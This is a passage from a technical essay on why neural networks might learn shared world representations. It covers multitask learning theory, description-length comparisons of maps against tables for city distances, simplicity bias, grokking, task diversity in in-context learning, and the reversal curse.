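$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t w_t^\top$$

is greater than zero. The eigenvalue also measures the degree of diversity, because it shows how strongly the tasks depend on the direction they use least. For vectors of about unit length, Du and colleagues require $\lambda_k$ to be at least a fixed fraction of $1/k$, which is its value when the tasks use all directions equally.

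If we ignore offsets, the row question on the grid has the vector $(1,0)$ and the column question has $(0,1)$. Together they give $\lambda_2 = 0.5$. The row and distance questions, with vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, also span the space, but less evenly, so $\lambda_2$ falls to about 0.19.

If a hundred tasks all ask for some multiple of the row, every weight vector has the form $(a_t, 0)$, so $\lambda_2 = 0$. Each task multiplies the second feature by zero, so a feature map that returns the row and random noise fits the training data as well as the correct one. If the learner then keeps these features fixed and has to answer the column question, the features may contain no information about the column, in which case no number of new examples would help.

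Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extended the definition to non-linear features and task functions. They compare the error a wrong feature map adds on the worst new task with the error it adds on the average training task. Roughly, the tasks have diversity $\nu$ if the first error is never more than $1/\nu$ times the second. Their error bound for a new task divides the error from learning the features by $\nu$, so a small $\nu$ can cancel the benefit of many training examples.

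Real collections of tasks will often fall between full coverage and none. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, worked out the best achievable rate for linear regression when the tasks use some directions much less than others. The error is the sine of the largest angle between the true feature subspace and the estimated one, so it runs from 0 to 1. Up to constants, the best rate is

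$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda_k\, nT}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda_k^2\, n^2 T}}.$$

One of their examples has $T-1$ tasks that depend on one coordinate and a single task that depends on another. With 100 tasks, 100 input dimensions and 10,000 examples per task, $\lambda_2$ is 0.01 and the rate is about 0.11. If the tasks were split evenly between the two coordinates, the rate would be about 0.014. Learning the single task on its own gives about 0.10, so the other 99 tasks don't help find its coordinate. By the same reasoning, if only one view depends on some part of a latent state, we shouldn't expect training on many other views to make that part easier to learn.

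Besides coverage, recovering the shared features depends on how the learner combines the tasks. Cai and colleagues describe a case in which computing an ordinary least-squares estimate for each task and pooling the estimates fails to recover the shared features, no matter how many tasks there are. Rescaling the estimates to even out their errors solves the problem.

### When tasks harm each other

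*Negative transfer* occurs when data from other tasks worsen performance on a task (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey on Negative Transfer*). It can happen even with unlimited data. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. One task is to report $x_1$, the other is to report $x_2$, and the network has room for only one feature, $h = x_1\cos\theta + x_2\sin\theta$. The lowest possible mean squared errors are $\sin^2\theta$ on the first task and $\cos^2\theta$ on the second. They add up to 1 for every $\theta$, whereas two separate networks with one feature each would make no errors.

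If nine-tenths of the examples belong to the first task, average training error is lowest at $\theta = 0$. The network then solves the first task perfectly but does no better on the second than always guessing the mean.

*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists both of these causes, conflicting features and unequal amounts of data, and adds a third: a weight update that helps one task may undo progress on another. This could happen even when the tasks depend on the same latent state.

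This is consistent with Baxter's theorem, which limits the gap between training error and true error. In the example with one feature, the gap can be zero while both errors are large. Baxter also proved that the bound on the number of examples needed per task never increases as tasks are added, but the network may still be unable to fit them all.

A larger network can use separate hidden units for unrelated tasks. Caruana trained one network on 120 functions, each of which used three variables from the same set of six. The training data didn't specify which functions were related, but functions with more variables in common shared more hidden units, and functions with none in common tended to use different units.

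A learner has no general guarantee of working out which tasks are informative about its target task. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) considers a learner with data from many tasks, only some of which are informative about the target. If the learner knows how closely each task is related to the target, it can match or even beat the best worst-case rate. Without that knowledge, no algorithm can reach that rate in every case, however many examples each task has.

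### What the theorems take for granted

In all these results, the set-up requires the learner to pass every task through the same feature map $h$. Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that a correct shared map exists and that the learner's model can express it. Neither Baxter nor Maurer and colleagues assume this, but their guarantees are useful only if some available feature map serves most of the tasks well.

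Predictors of the form $f_t(h(x))$ all share $h$, but $h$ can encode the state more than once. Suppose $h$ has room for four features on the grid. It could compute the row and column once for the first two questions, then compute both again, with different weights, for the distance question. Baxter's guarantee holds for every setting of the weights, so it covers this solution as well as the one with a single encoding. A smaller feature map would need fewer examples, but the theorem gives no reason to expect training to produce a single encoding when $h$ has room for two.

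The theorems also don't fix the form of the features. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $z$ with $Az$ and each $w_t$ with $(A^{-1})^\top w_t$ leaves every answer unchanged, so the data for linear tasks can determine the features only up to such a change of coordinates. For example, two networks could both learn the grid perfectly while one encoded row and column and the other encoded their sum and difference.

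Most of the theory also assumes that the learner finds the best fit, without explaining how. Maurer and colleagues explicitly set this question aside. According to *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026), the question remains largely open even when the features are linear, because the learner has to find both the features and the task weights, which multiply each other.

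*Weight decay*, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, may partly explain why networks share features across tasks. Take a hidden unit with input weights $u$ and a vector $v$ of output weights, one for each task. If the unit outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise, doubling $u$ and halving $v$ doesn't change the network's outputs. Under such rescaling, the penalty $\tfrac12(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)$ is smallest when the two vectors are equally long, and it then equals $\|u\|\,\|v\|$. Suppose 100 tasks use the same feature with weight 1, and $u$ has length 1 before rescaling. The smallest penalty is $\sqrt{100} = 10$ for a single shared unit and 100 for 100 separate copies. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) proves a general version of this bias toward shared units.

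This preference depends on the network being able to change its features. *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that Gaussian process regression with a fixed kernel, which in effect sets its features in advance, can't transfer anything between tasks. The weight-decay result also describes the minimum of the penalised training error, which gradient descent may not reach.

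Shared units in a trained network don't prove that the network represents a shared state. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) shows that, under weight decay, training on several tasks together can produce very different functions from training on each alone, without assuming that the tasks are similar. Some of the sharing may therefore come from weight decay, even between tasks that have no latent state in common.

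## When one shared state is shorter than separate tables

The argument's third premise is that encoding the state once takes fewer bits than encoding it separately for each task. Whether that is true depends on the tasks and, to some extent, on how we count the bits.

### Two-part codes

According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), a review of the field, Jorma Rissanen introduced the *minimum description length principle* in 1978. The principle is that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares sequences of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line program can print it. Another records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it.

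The simplest version of the principle uses a *two-part code*. The first part describes a hypothesis $H$, and the second describes the data $D$ with the help of $H$. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H), \qquad L(D \mid H) = -\log_2 P(D \mid H),$$

where $L$ is a length in bits and $P(D \mid H)$ is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. An answer that $H$ predicts with certainty adds nothing to the second part. An answer to which $H$ gives a probability of 1/2 adds one bit, and an answer that could be any of 4,096 equally likely values adds 12.

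Grünwald's standard example is fitting a polynomial to noisy points. A higher degree means more coefficients to describe but smaller errors to correct, so the total description length is usually lowest at an intermediate degree.

When the data are questions and answers, we only need to describe the answers. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a message between two people who both have the questions. The sender transmits a hypothesis, then whatever else the receiver needs to work out every answer.

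### A table or a map

This count is an illustration, not a measurement of any network. It uses the 5,075 cities on which Park trained networks. Park named each city with a random number, so the names contain no information about location. The coordinates are longitude and latitude in degrees, multiplied by ten and treated as points on a flat plane. The distances are rounded to whole numbers. Every coordinate and distance then fits into 12 bits.

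The cities form $5{,}075 \times 5{,}074 / 2 = 12{,}875{,}275$ pairs. At 12 bits per distance, a full table takes about 154.5 million bits. A map takes 24 bits per city, or 121,800 bits, plus a short formula for the distance between two points. Both reproduce every distance exactly, so the second part of each code is empty. The map is shorter by a factor of nearly 1,270. Adding one more city would add 60,900 bits to the table and 24 to the map.

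If the data contain fewer distances, the table gets shorter but the map stays the same length. If we leave out the formula, the table and the map are equally long at $121{,}800 / 12 = 10{,}150$ distances, or two per city. This is also roughly the number of distances needed to determine the map, because each city has two coordinates. With far fewer distances, many different maps fit the data, and storing one of them takes more bits than storing the distances. Each distance beyond 10,150 adds 12 bits to the table and none to the map.

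Other questions about the cities have coarser answers, so a table of answers is cheaper and a map takes longer to pay for itself:

| Task | Bits per answer | Answers needed to break even | Answers per city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | 12 | 10,150 | 2 |
| Angle formed by three cities, in whole degrees | 8 | 15,225 | 3 |
| Compass direction, one of eight | 3 | 40,600 | 8 |
| Whether two line segments cross | 1 | 121,800 | 24 |

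Park's training sets had a million examples per task. With that much data, the map is a shorter description of each task than a table, even for a network that learns only that task.

So even a single task can favour a map if it is *relational*, meaning each answer depends on two or more cities. The number of possible questions then grows at least with the square of the number of cities, while the map's size grows only linearly.

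### What sharing adds

Park used seven relational tasks. A network that kept a separate map for each task would need 852,600 bits for the maps, compared with 121,800 for one shared map. The formulas for the tasks take about the same number of bits either way.

Sharing therefore saves a further factor of seven, but this is only 730,800 bits, while replacing the full distance table with a map saves more than 154 million. A learner might prefer short descriptions strongly enough to replace the tables with maps, but not strongly enough to merge the maps.

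In general, let $z_k$ be the part of the latent state that task $k$ needs, and let $z$ be everything that at least one task needs. If the formulas cost the same in both designs, sharing saves

$$\sum_k L(z_k) - L(z).$$

If all $K$ tasks need the whole state, the saving is $(K-1)\,L(z)$. This is nearly right for the cities. Distances don't depend on the map's origin or orientation, but leaving those out shortens a map by only three numbers. Tasks with coarse answers might manage with coarser coordinates, which would make their separate maps shorter and reduce the saving.

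A shared state is no shorter than separate tables when the facts it holds are unrelated. Suppose seven tasks each ask for a different 12-bit fact about a city, and the facts are statistically independent. Each table takes 60,900 bits, and an encoding of all seven facts takes 426,300, the same as the separate tables combined. Real facts about cities would fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared, since climate and language, for example, both depend partly on location.

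The saving also shrinks if one encoding doesn't suit every task. A network that shares a map has to convert it into the form each task uses. The conversion is worthwhile only if it takes fewer bits than a second map would.

Sharing matters most when no single task has enough data to justify a map. Suppose that training includes 6,000 distances and 8,000 angles. A table of the distances takes 72,000 bits and a table of the angles takes 64,000, so each is shorter than a map of 121,800 bits. Together the tables take 136,000 bits, so one shared map is shorter if the formulas for computing distances and angles from it take less than 14,200 bits. In that case, a learner that minimises description length should use a map if it learns the tasks together and tables if it learns them separately.

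### When the input already determines the state

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves several theorems about when a shared encoding is the simpler solution. In the paper's setting, the latent state $z$ consists of $d$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$. The network receives other bits $x = \psi(z)$, where $\psi$ is an invertible function, so the input determines the state but may scramble it. A task is any function of $x$ with numerical values.

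They measure complexity by *degree*. Any function of bits can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products, in which each bit appears at most once per product. The degree is the number of bits in the largest product that the sum uses. For example, the larger of two bits is

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_1 x_2,$$

which has degree 2. If a function has several outputs, its degree is the sum of the degrees of the outputs.

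A *flat* realization of a task computes the answer directly from $x$. A *hierarchical* realization first computes a $d$-bit representation $\Phi(x)$ and then applies a task function $g$ to it. Its complexity is the degree of $\Phi$ plus the degree of $g$.

Two hidden switches, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are each up ($+1$) or down ($-1$). The network receives the state of the first switch, $x_1 = z_1$, and of a light that is on when the switches match, $x_2 = z_1 z_2$. The second switch is then $z_2 = x_1 x_2$. Recovering the first switch uses one input and recovering the second uses two, for a total of $1 + 2 = 3$.

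Suppose the task is to report $z_1 + z_2$. The flat solution, $x_1 + x_1 x_2$, has degree 2. The degrees in the hierarchical solution add up to 4, with 3 from the switches and 1 from adding them.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for a single task, the best flat solution is never more complex than a hierarchical one. Substituting the formulas for $\Phi$ into $g$ gives a flat solution. Each latent bit appears at most once in any product of $g$, so the flat solution's degree can't exceed the sum of the degrees in $\Phi$. The hierarchical solution's complexity includes both that sum and the complexity of $g$.

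With many tasks, the network pays for $\Phi$ only once. Let the *saving* on a task be the degree of its best flat solution minus the degree of its task function $g$. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{cost of flat solutions} - \text{cost of shared solution} \;\ge\; \sum_i \text{saving}_i - d^2.$$

$\Phi$ computes $d$ latent bits from the input, each with a function of degree at most $d$, so its total degree is at most $d^2$. The shared solution therefore has a lower total degree than the separate tables once the reductions in degree from using $\Phi$ add up to more than $d^2$.

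For the switches, suppose the tasks are to report different weighted sums, such as $z_1 + z_2$ and $2z_1 - z_2$. Each solution has length 2 if it is direct and 1 if it builds on $\Phi$, so each task saves 1. With five tasks, the flat solutions have a total length of 10, and the shared solution has length $5 + 3 = 8$, including 3 for $\Phi$. The theorem guarantees that sharing is shorter once the total saving exceeds $d^2 = 4$, which takes five tasks, although sharing is already shorter with four. A task can save at most $d-1$, so with ten latent bits the guarantee requires at least 12 tasks.

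Some tasks have a negative saving. For example, reporting whether the light is on takes 1 unit from the input, which contains the answer, but 2 from the switches. Zhang and colleagues cite reconstructing the input as a practical example of a poor training task, because the network can copy the input without learning any representation. They expect predicting the hidden parts of an image to work better.

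This result also covers a case that the theorems on training examples leave open, where a network encodes the state separately for each task. The single-task theorem shows that a solution with a private representation is never shorter than the task's flat solution. So if a solution with one shared representation is shorter than all the flat solutions combined, it is also shorter than one with a private copy for each task.

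### Which variables a shared encoding recovers

The multi-task theorem doesn't determine which encoding is simplest. The network could encode the two switches, or it could encode the first switch and whether the two match. Both encodings contain the whole state. Under the first encoding, reporting the second switch uses one encoded value and reporting whether the switches match uses two. Under the second encoding, those numbers are swapped.

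Zhang and colleagues prove that such differences cancel out as the number of tasks grows, if the tasks are sampled uniformly at random from all functions of the state. The average complexity of the tasks is then the same under every encoding that preserves the full state. Switching encodings only rearranges the functions, so each task that becomes simpler is offset by others that become more complex. Most random functions have the highest possible degree in any encoding, which makes them the counterpart of Grünwald's coin tosses.

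A slight preference for simple tasks changes the result. Suppose we first draw a number $k$ from 1 to $d$, with every value having nonzero probability, and then draw a random task with degree at most $k$ in the true latent bits. As the number of tasks grows, the simplest representation recovers the latent bits exactly, apart from their order and signs.

Rewriting all the functions of degree at most $k$ in the true bits for another encoding raises their average degree if any of them ends up with a degree above $k$, because the original set contained no such function. For $k = 1$, only reordering the bits and flipping their signs avoids this increase. In the switch example, more of these tasks require the state of the second switch than require whether the switches match, so encoding the two switches gives a lower average degree.

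In this theorem, the "true" variables are the ones in which the training tasks tend to be simple. If most questions were about the first switch and whether the two switches match, the shortest encoding would contain a bit for matching, even though the physical objects are two switches. The theorem supports the claim that shared training recovers the variables that make its tasks simple, which may differ from those a physicist would choose.

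The theorem also needs some tasks of degree 1, whose answers give a latent bit almost directly. Zhang and colleagues give a three-bit counterexample in which every task has degree 2 or 3, and encoding $(z_1, z_1 z_2, z_1 z_3)$ scores exactly the same as encoding $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$. They conjecture that such ties are rare with more latent bits, and that the requirement could be dropped in many settings.

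Two further assumptions limit what the theorem implies for real networks. First, it requires every task to go through $\Phi$, which can hold only $d$ bits, so the setup itself rules out a second copy of the state. Second, it assumes that the network finds the shortest solution.

### Architecture and new inputs

Degree measures how simple a polynomial is, but other functions may be easy for a real network to compute. Zhang and colleagues represent this by changing the functions' building blocks. The recovery theorem still holds if the new blocks preserve the degree of every product. Otherwise, the simplest encoding can be a scrambled version of the latent bits. For example, if a network could multiply two bits more easily than it could read one of them, it might encode whether the two switches match instead of the state of the second switch.

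They tested the theory on small networks whose inputs were products of up to five of ten latent bits. The networks learned 1, 4, 8 or 64 tasks. With 64 tasks, a linear probe recovered the latent bits with much less error than with one task. But the networks used the activation function $\sigma(x) = x^2$, chosen to suit polynomials, and the error was very sensitive to that choice in preliminary experiments. The experiment therefore supports the theorem under favourable conditions but doesn't show how ordinary networks behave.

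In another test, they changed half of the activation functions in a transformer's feed-forward layers to $x$ or $x^2$ and trained it to predict the motion of falling and colliding balls. Both this network and a standard transformer fitted the training data almost perfectly, but on balls larger and faster than any in training, the modified network's error was less than half the standard transformer's.

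Recovering the latent bits can also help with unfamiliar states. Suppose that in training at most $r$ of the latent bits are ever $-1$. A flat solution of low degree may fit those states and fail on the rest. For a certain class of tasks, Zhang and colleagues prove that every lowest-degree flat solution has a mean squared error above 1 over all states, which is worse than always answering 0, since the correct answers are $+1$ or $-1$. A solution built on the recovered bits makes no errors. The proof applies only to tasks that are much simpler in terms of the latent bits than the input, so a shared encoding doesn't guarantee this advantage for every new question.

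### Why the two counts disagree about one task

With a single task, a map is favoured by a factor of more than a thousand in the city example, but a representation is never favoured in the theorem. These results don't contradict each other because they measure different quantities.

The theorem is about how much computation it takes to get an answer from an input that already determines the state. If each city's name encoded its coordinates, for example, a network would have nothing to store. For a single task, such as computing the distance between two cities, decoding the coordinates first would just be an extra step.

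Park's city names contain no coordinates, so the network can't compute distances from the names alone and has to store either the locations or the distances in its weights. The bit count measures this storage but not how hard the formula is to compute.

Degree hardly depends on how much information a function stores. Park drew the names from the numbers 0 to 9,999, so a pair of names fits into 28 bits, and any function of 28 bits has degree at most 28. This limit holds even for a table of 12.9 million unrelated distances. A polynomial in 28 bits can have up to 268 million coefficients, and its degree doesn't depend on how many it has. A map that turned the two names into coordinates would have to output more than 40 varying bits, each of which adds at least 1 to the total degree. By this measure the table is simpler than the map, although the table contains over a thousand times as much information.

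The environment determines which count matters more. On the three-by-three grid, the list of moves determines the cell, so the model mostly needs computation, and sharing helps when several questions need the same result. For arbitrary names, the model mostly needs storage, and one relational task may be enough for sharing to help. A language model needs both, since it has to store where a city is and work out from context which city a sentence is about.

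### Shorter in which language?

A description length depends on a code. Grünwald notes that the same hypothesis can have a long description in one code and a short one in another, and that someone who has already seen the data could design a code that describes them with a single "1". Fixing the code before seeing the data prevents this but still leaves many codes to choose from.

The standard reply is the *invariance theorem*. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. This is enough for the comparison between the map and the full distance table, because a language could describe the table as briefly as the map only if it had about 154 million bits of distances built in.

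Smaller differences depend more on the choice of language. If the distance formula took 10,000 bits in some language, the break-even point would move from 10,150 distances to about 10,980. A constant of a million bits could reverse the comparison between seven maps and one. Grünwald accepts that little follows from the theorem for small samples. The more refined versions of the principle remove much of the arbitrariness, but only for models that meet certain regularity conditions.

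For a neural network, the relevant description is a set of weights. Yang and colleagues point out that a two-part code requires rounding the weights to some precision, and that this precision affects the balance between the two parts. According to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), the description length of the weights also depends on a prior, a probability distribution over weights chosen in advance. The prior in effect sets the inductive bias of a learner that minimises total length. A map that is short as a computer program could therefore be long as a set of weights if the network needs many precise weights to calculate distances.

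Alternatively, a *prequential code* avoids describing the weights. The sender and receiver train identical networks as they go, and the sender encodes each new batch of answers using the network trained on the earlier ones. Starting with an untrained network, each distance would take 12 bits at first and fewer as the network learned the map. Yang and colleagues prove that for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the number of extra bits compared with using the final network from the start is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the final weights.

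That bound can be loose, because the number of extra bits also depends on how quickly the network learns. If a network needed a million distances to learn the map, it would have used about 12 million bits to learn something that can be written down in 121,800 bits.

Limits on computation also matter. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines the structural information in a dataset as the information in the model that gives the shortest description under a fixed computing budget, so the best model may change with the budget. In a network with only a few layers, a longer list of heuristics might work better than a compact state that takes many steps to use. This is unlikely to matter much for the city map, because the distance formula is quick to compute, but it could matter for a state that changes with every move in a long game.

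### When the data never reach break-even

Training data from the open world are uneven. A large city may appear in thousands of statements about distance or direction, and a village in only one. If the data contain only one distance for a village, storing it separately takes 12 bits, whereas adding the village to an existing map takes 24.

The shortest description can therefore be a mixture, with a map for the well-documented places and a table for the rest. Even a learner that minimised description length perfectly would not put everything into one shared state. Several tasks together can still make it shorter to put a particular place on the map. Storing one distance, one angle and two compass directions for a village takes $12 + 8 + 3 + 3 = 26$ bits, slightly more than adding the village to the map, although no single one of the three tasks would justify adding it.

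Description length also can't fully explain why networks form maps. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found that networks learned a geometric layout of a sparse graph even when the layout was no more compact than a list of the graph's connections.

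## Whether training finds the shorter description

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, changes the weights slightly at each step in the direction that lowers the training error. This rule doesn't take into account how many bits are needed to describe the solution. If training tends to reach solutions with short descriptions anyway, the cause must be something else, such as the way weights map onto functions or an added penalty on large weights.

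### Simple functions occupy more of weight space

Every setting of a network's weights produces a function from inputs to outputs. Different settings can produce the same function, and some functions are produced by far more settings than others.

Suppose a single unit takes two inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and outputs the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. If we draw $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ independently from the same normal distribution, each of the six functions that ignore at least one input, such as "always $+1$" or "copy $x_1$", comes up 10.8% of the time. Each of eight functions that depend on both inputs, such as "both are $+1$", comes up 4.4% of the time. A single unit can't compute the other two functions, "the inputs match" and "the inputs differ".

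Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that deep networks have the same kind of bias. They relied on a general bound for maps from inputs to outputs,

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f) + b},$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce the function $f$, $K(f)$ approximates the length of its shortest description, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that don't depend on $f$. A function with a long description must then be rare. The bound is only an upper limit, though. As *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out, it implies that any bias a network has should be towards simplicity, but not that the network has one.

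The evidence that networks have a bias towards simplicity is mostly experimental. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), networks with random weights strongly favour Boolean functions whose lists of outputs compress well. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) concludes that training comes close to random sampling. It also notes that the bias helps only if the data have a simple structure, and would probably hurt on more random data.

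This work is about functions, not the mechanisms that compute them, so a network with one shared encoding and a network with several separate ones count as the same if they give the same answers. The bias may help explain why training avoids a lookup table that fails on new inputs, but not why it would merge several encodings that all work.

### Grokking

A network sometimes memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them, a pattern called *grokking*. In one run in *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a transformer learned division modulo 97 from a subset of the possible problems. It got at least 99% of the training problems right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% after about 79,000 steps.

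*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay by the size of the weights. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a *logit*. Once the right answer always has the highest score, the network can still lower its training error by widening the gap, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay, the penalty on squared weights, favours smaller ones. If a network contains both a memorising mechanism and a general one, training gradually strengthens whichever produces larger logits from smaller weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more *efficient* mechanism. Grokking happens when the general mechanism is more efficient but takes longer to learn. In a simple simulation, the delay disappeared when both mechanisms were equally quick to learn, and the general one never grew when it was less efficient.

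A memorising mechanism has to store something new for almost every additional example, so its efficiency should fall as the training set grows. A general mechanism already gives the right answer for new examples, so its efficiency should stay the same. The general mechanism should therefore be more efficient above some critical amount of data. This threshold is much like the break-even point between a table of distances and a map, except that the comparison is in the size of the weights rather than in bits.

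Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible problems. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that had learned the general method did not.

They also took networks that had already learned addition perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the same data. Below a certain amount of data, accuracy on the remaining problems fell almost to zero, even though the networks had seen no new or conflicting examples. They lost the general solution because memorising had become more efficient. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. In 200 runs near the threshold, with between 1,500 and 2,050 training problems, at least six networks ended with a mixture of memorisation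 and the general solution, and had middling accuracy. One of them got 83% of the unseen problems right.

This is strong evidence that training can replace a table with a rule when the rule is more efficient. The theory is incomplete, however, because grokking also happens without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some other effect that favours efficient mechanisms. They also expect the results to be less clear-cut in realistic training, where a network has many mechanisms of intermediate speed and efficiency. Addition modulo 113 is a single task, so these experiments don't test whether a network would merge working encodings from different tasks.

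### How many tasks it takes

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues directly varied the number of tasks. Each task was a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. They drew $M$ of these vectors in advance and used only those in training. Each training sequence used one vector. The network saw up to 16 pairs $(x, y)$, where $y = w^\top x$ plus noise, and had to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the pairs before it.

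If only those $M$ vectors can occur, the best strategy is to check how well each one fits the pairs so far and average them accordingly:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \bigl(y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j\bigr)^2\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This requires a stored list of vectors. The alternative is *ridge regression*, which estimates $w$ from the pairs alone,

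$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where $X$ and $y$ collect the earlier inputs and answers. It needs no list and is the best strategy if $w$ can be any vector drawn from a normal distribution.

With up to about 64 vectors, the transformer made nearly the same predictions as the list strategy, doing very well on the training vectors and poorly on new ones. With more vectors, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

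The researchers then gave the network more sequences for each vector. With up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) vectors, this moved the network closer to the list strategy, as one might expect, since it had more chances to learn each entry. Above the threshold, with $2^{15}$ or more vectors, the extra data instead moved it closer to ridge regression, a general method, even though the list would have fitted the training data slightly better.

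One possible reason is that the ridge formula is a shorter description. A list of $2^{14}$ vectors contains about 131,000 numbers and grows with $M$, while the formula stays the same length. Limited memory alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Raventós and colleagues also compared the network with a blurred version of the list, as if each vector were stored only roughly, and the network still did better on new vectors.

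Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. In modular addition, the strength of weight decay made no difference, so the efficiency theory doesn't carry over unchanged. A smaller transformer switched between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ vectors, and making it deeper or wider raised its threshold. We would expect the opposite if, as Huh and colleagues conjecture, larger networks are more strongly biased towards simple solutions. A larger network may be able to store a longer list before it switches.

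The threshold rose only modestly with the size of the problem, to about $2^{15}$ for vectors of 16 numbers and $2^{16}$ for vectors of 32. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same two kinds of strategy in regression, classification, and predicting draws from urns. These experiments all compare a network's predictions with those of known strategies, so they don't show whether the network encodes $w$ internally.

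### Facts that work in only one direction

Facts in text are a harder case for the argument. "Daphne Barrington directed the film" and "the film's director is Daphne Barrington" are two views of one fact, so a network that stored the fact once should be able to name the director given the film, or the film given the director.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this by training language models on invented celebrities. Some facts always had the name before the description, others always had the description first, and a further set appeared in both orders to help the models learn that facts can be reversed. Each set had 30 facts with 30 wordings each. The largest GPT-3 model then answered new questions about them:

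| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model hadn't learned the reverse even weakly. When Berglund and colleagues gave it a description from the first set, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Varying the model size and training settings didn't help, and neither did a much larger dataset.

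GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities tested, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. The celebrity test is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in the training data. GPT-4 may also have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals, although models without that training had the same problem.

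Models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, but training fails to store it in a form that works both ways. Reversing a fact learned in training is the same kind of test as the new word "hop" on the grid.

However, the failure doesn't straightforwardly contradict the description-length argument, because the training data contained the tested facts in only one direction. A one-way entry fitted them perfectly, and a two-way entry would not have shortened the description. The facts that appeared in both orders are a bigger problem. Storing each of those once, with a general rule for reversal, could have been shorter than storing it twice. If the models found such a rule, they didn't apply it to the other facts.

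The training method greatly affects how well a model answers reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict the next token, with GLM, which learns to fill in blanks. After training on names followed by descriptions, GLM got about 80% of the reversed questions right and Llama got none. A modified training method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than models trained the ordinary way with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will only ever appear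 in one direction.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on synthetic biographies and found that wording each biography in several ways changed both how the models stored the facts and whether they could answer questions about them. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment, 30 wordings per fact didn't help with reversal, but all 30 kept the name and description in the same order. The two results suggest that the number of wordings matters less than whether they vary the part of the task on which the network must later generalise.

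### A map that saves nothing

A map of the cities saves a great deal, but a map of the sparse graphs that Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied saves almost nothing. They trained networks to memorise such graphs. Each example gives one node, and the network has to name a node connected to it. There are two quite different ways to store the connections. An *associative memory* gives each node an arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$, called its embedding, and keeps the connections in a separate matrix $W$. The score for answering $v$ when given $u$ is then

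$$\Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v).$$

This is a lookup table, and the embeddings don't encode which nodes are close together. A *geometric memory* has no such matrix. Its score is $\Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v)$, and the network gives nodes that are close in the graph similar embeddings. The embeddings therefore also contain information about pairs of nodes that never appear together in training.

Their main test used a *path-star graph*, in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central node. The network learned every connection in both directions. On 75% of the paths, it was also trained to name the first node after the centre when given the node at the far end. It was then tested on this task for the remaining paths.

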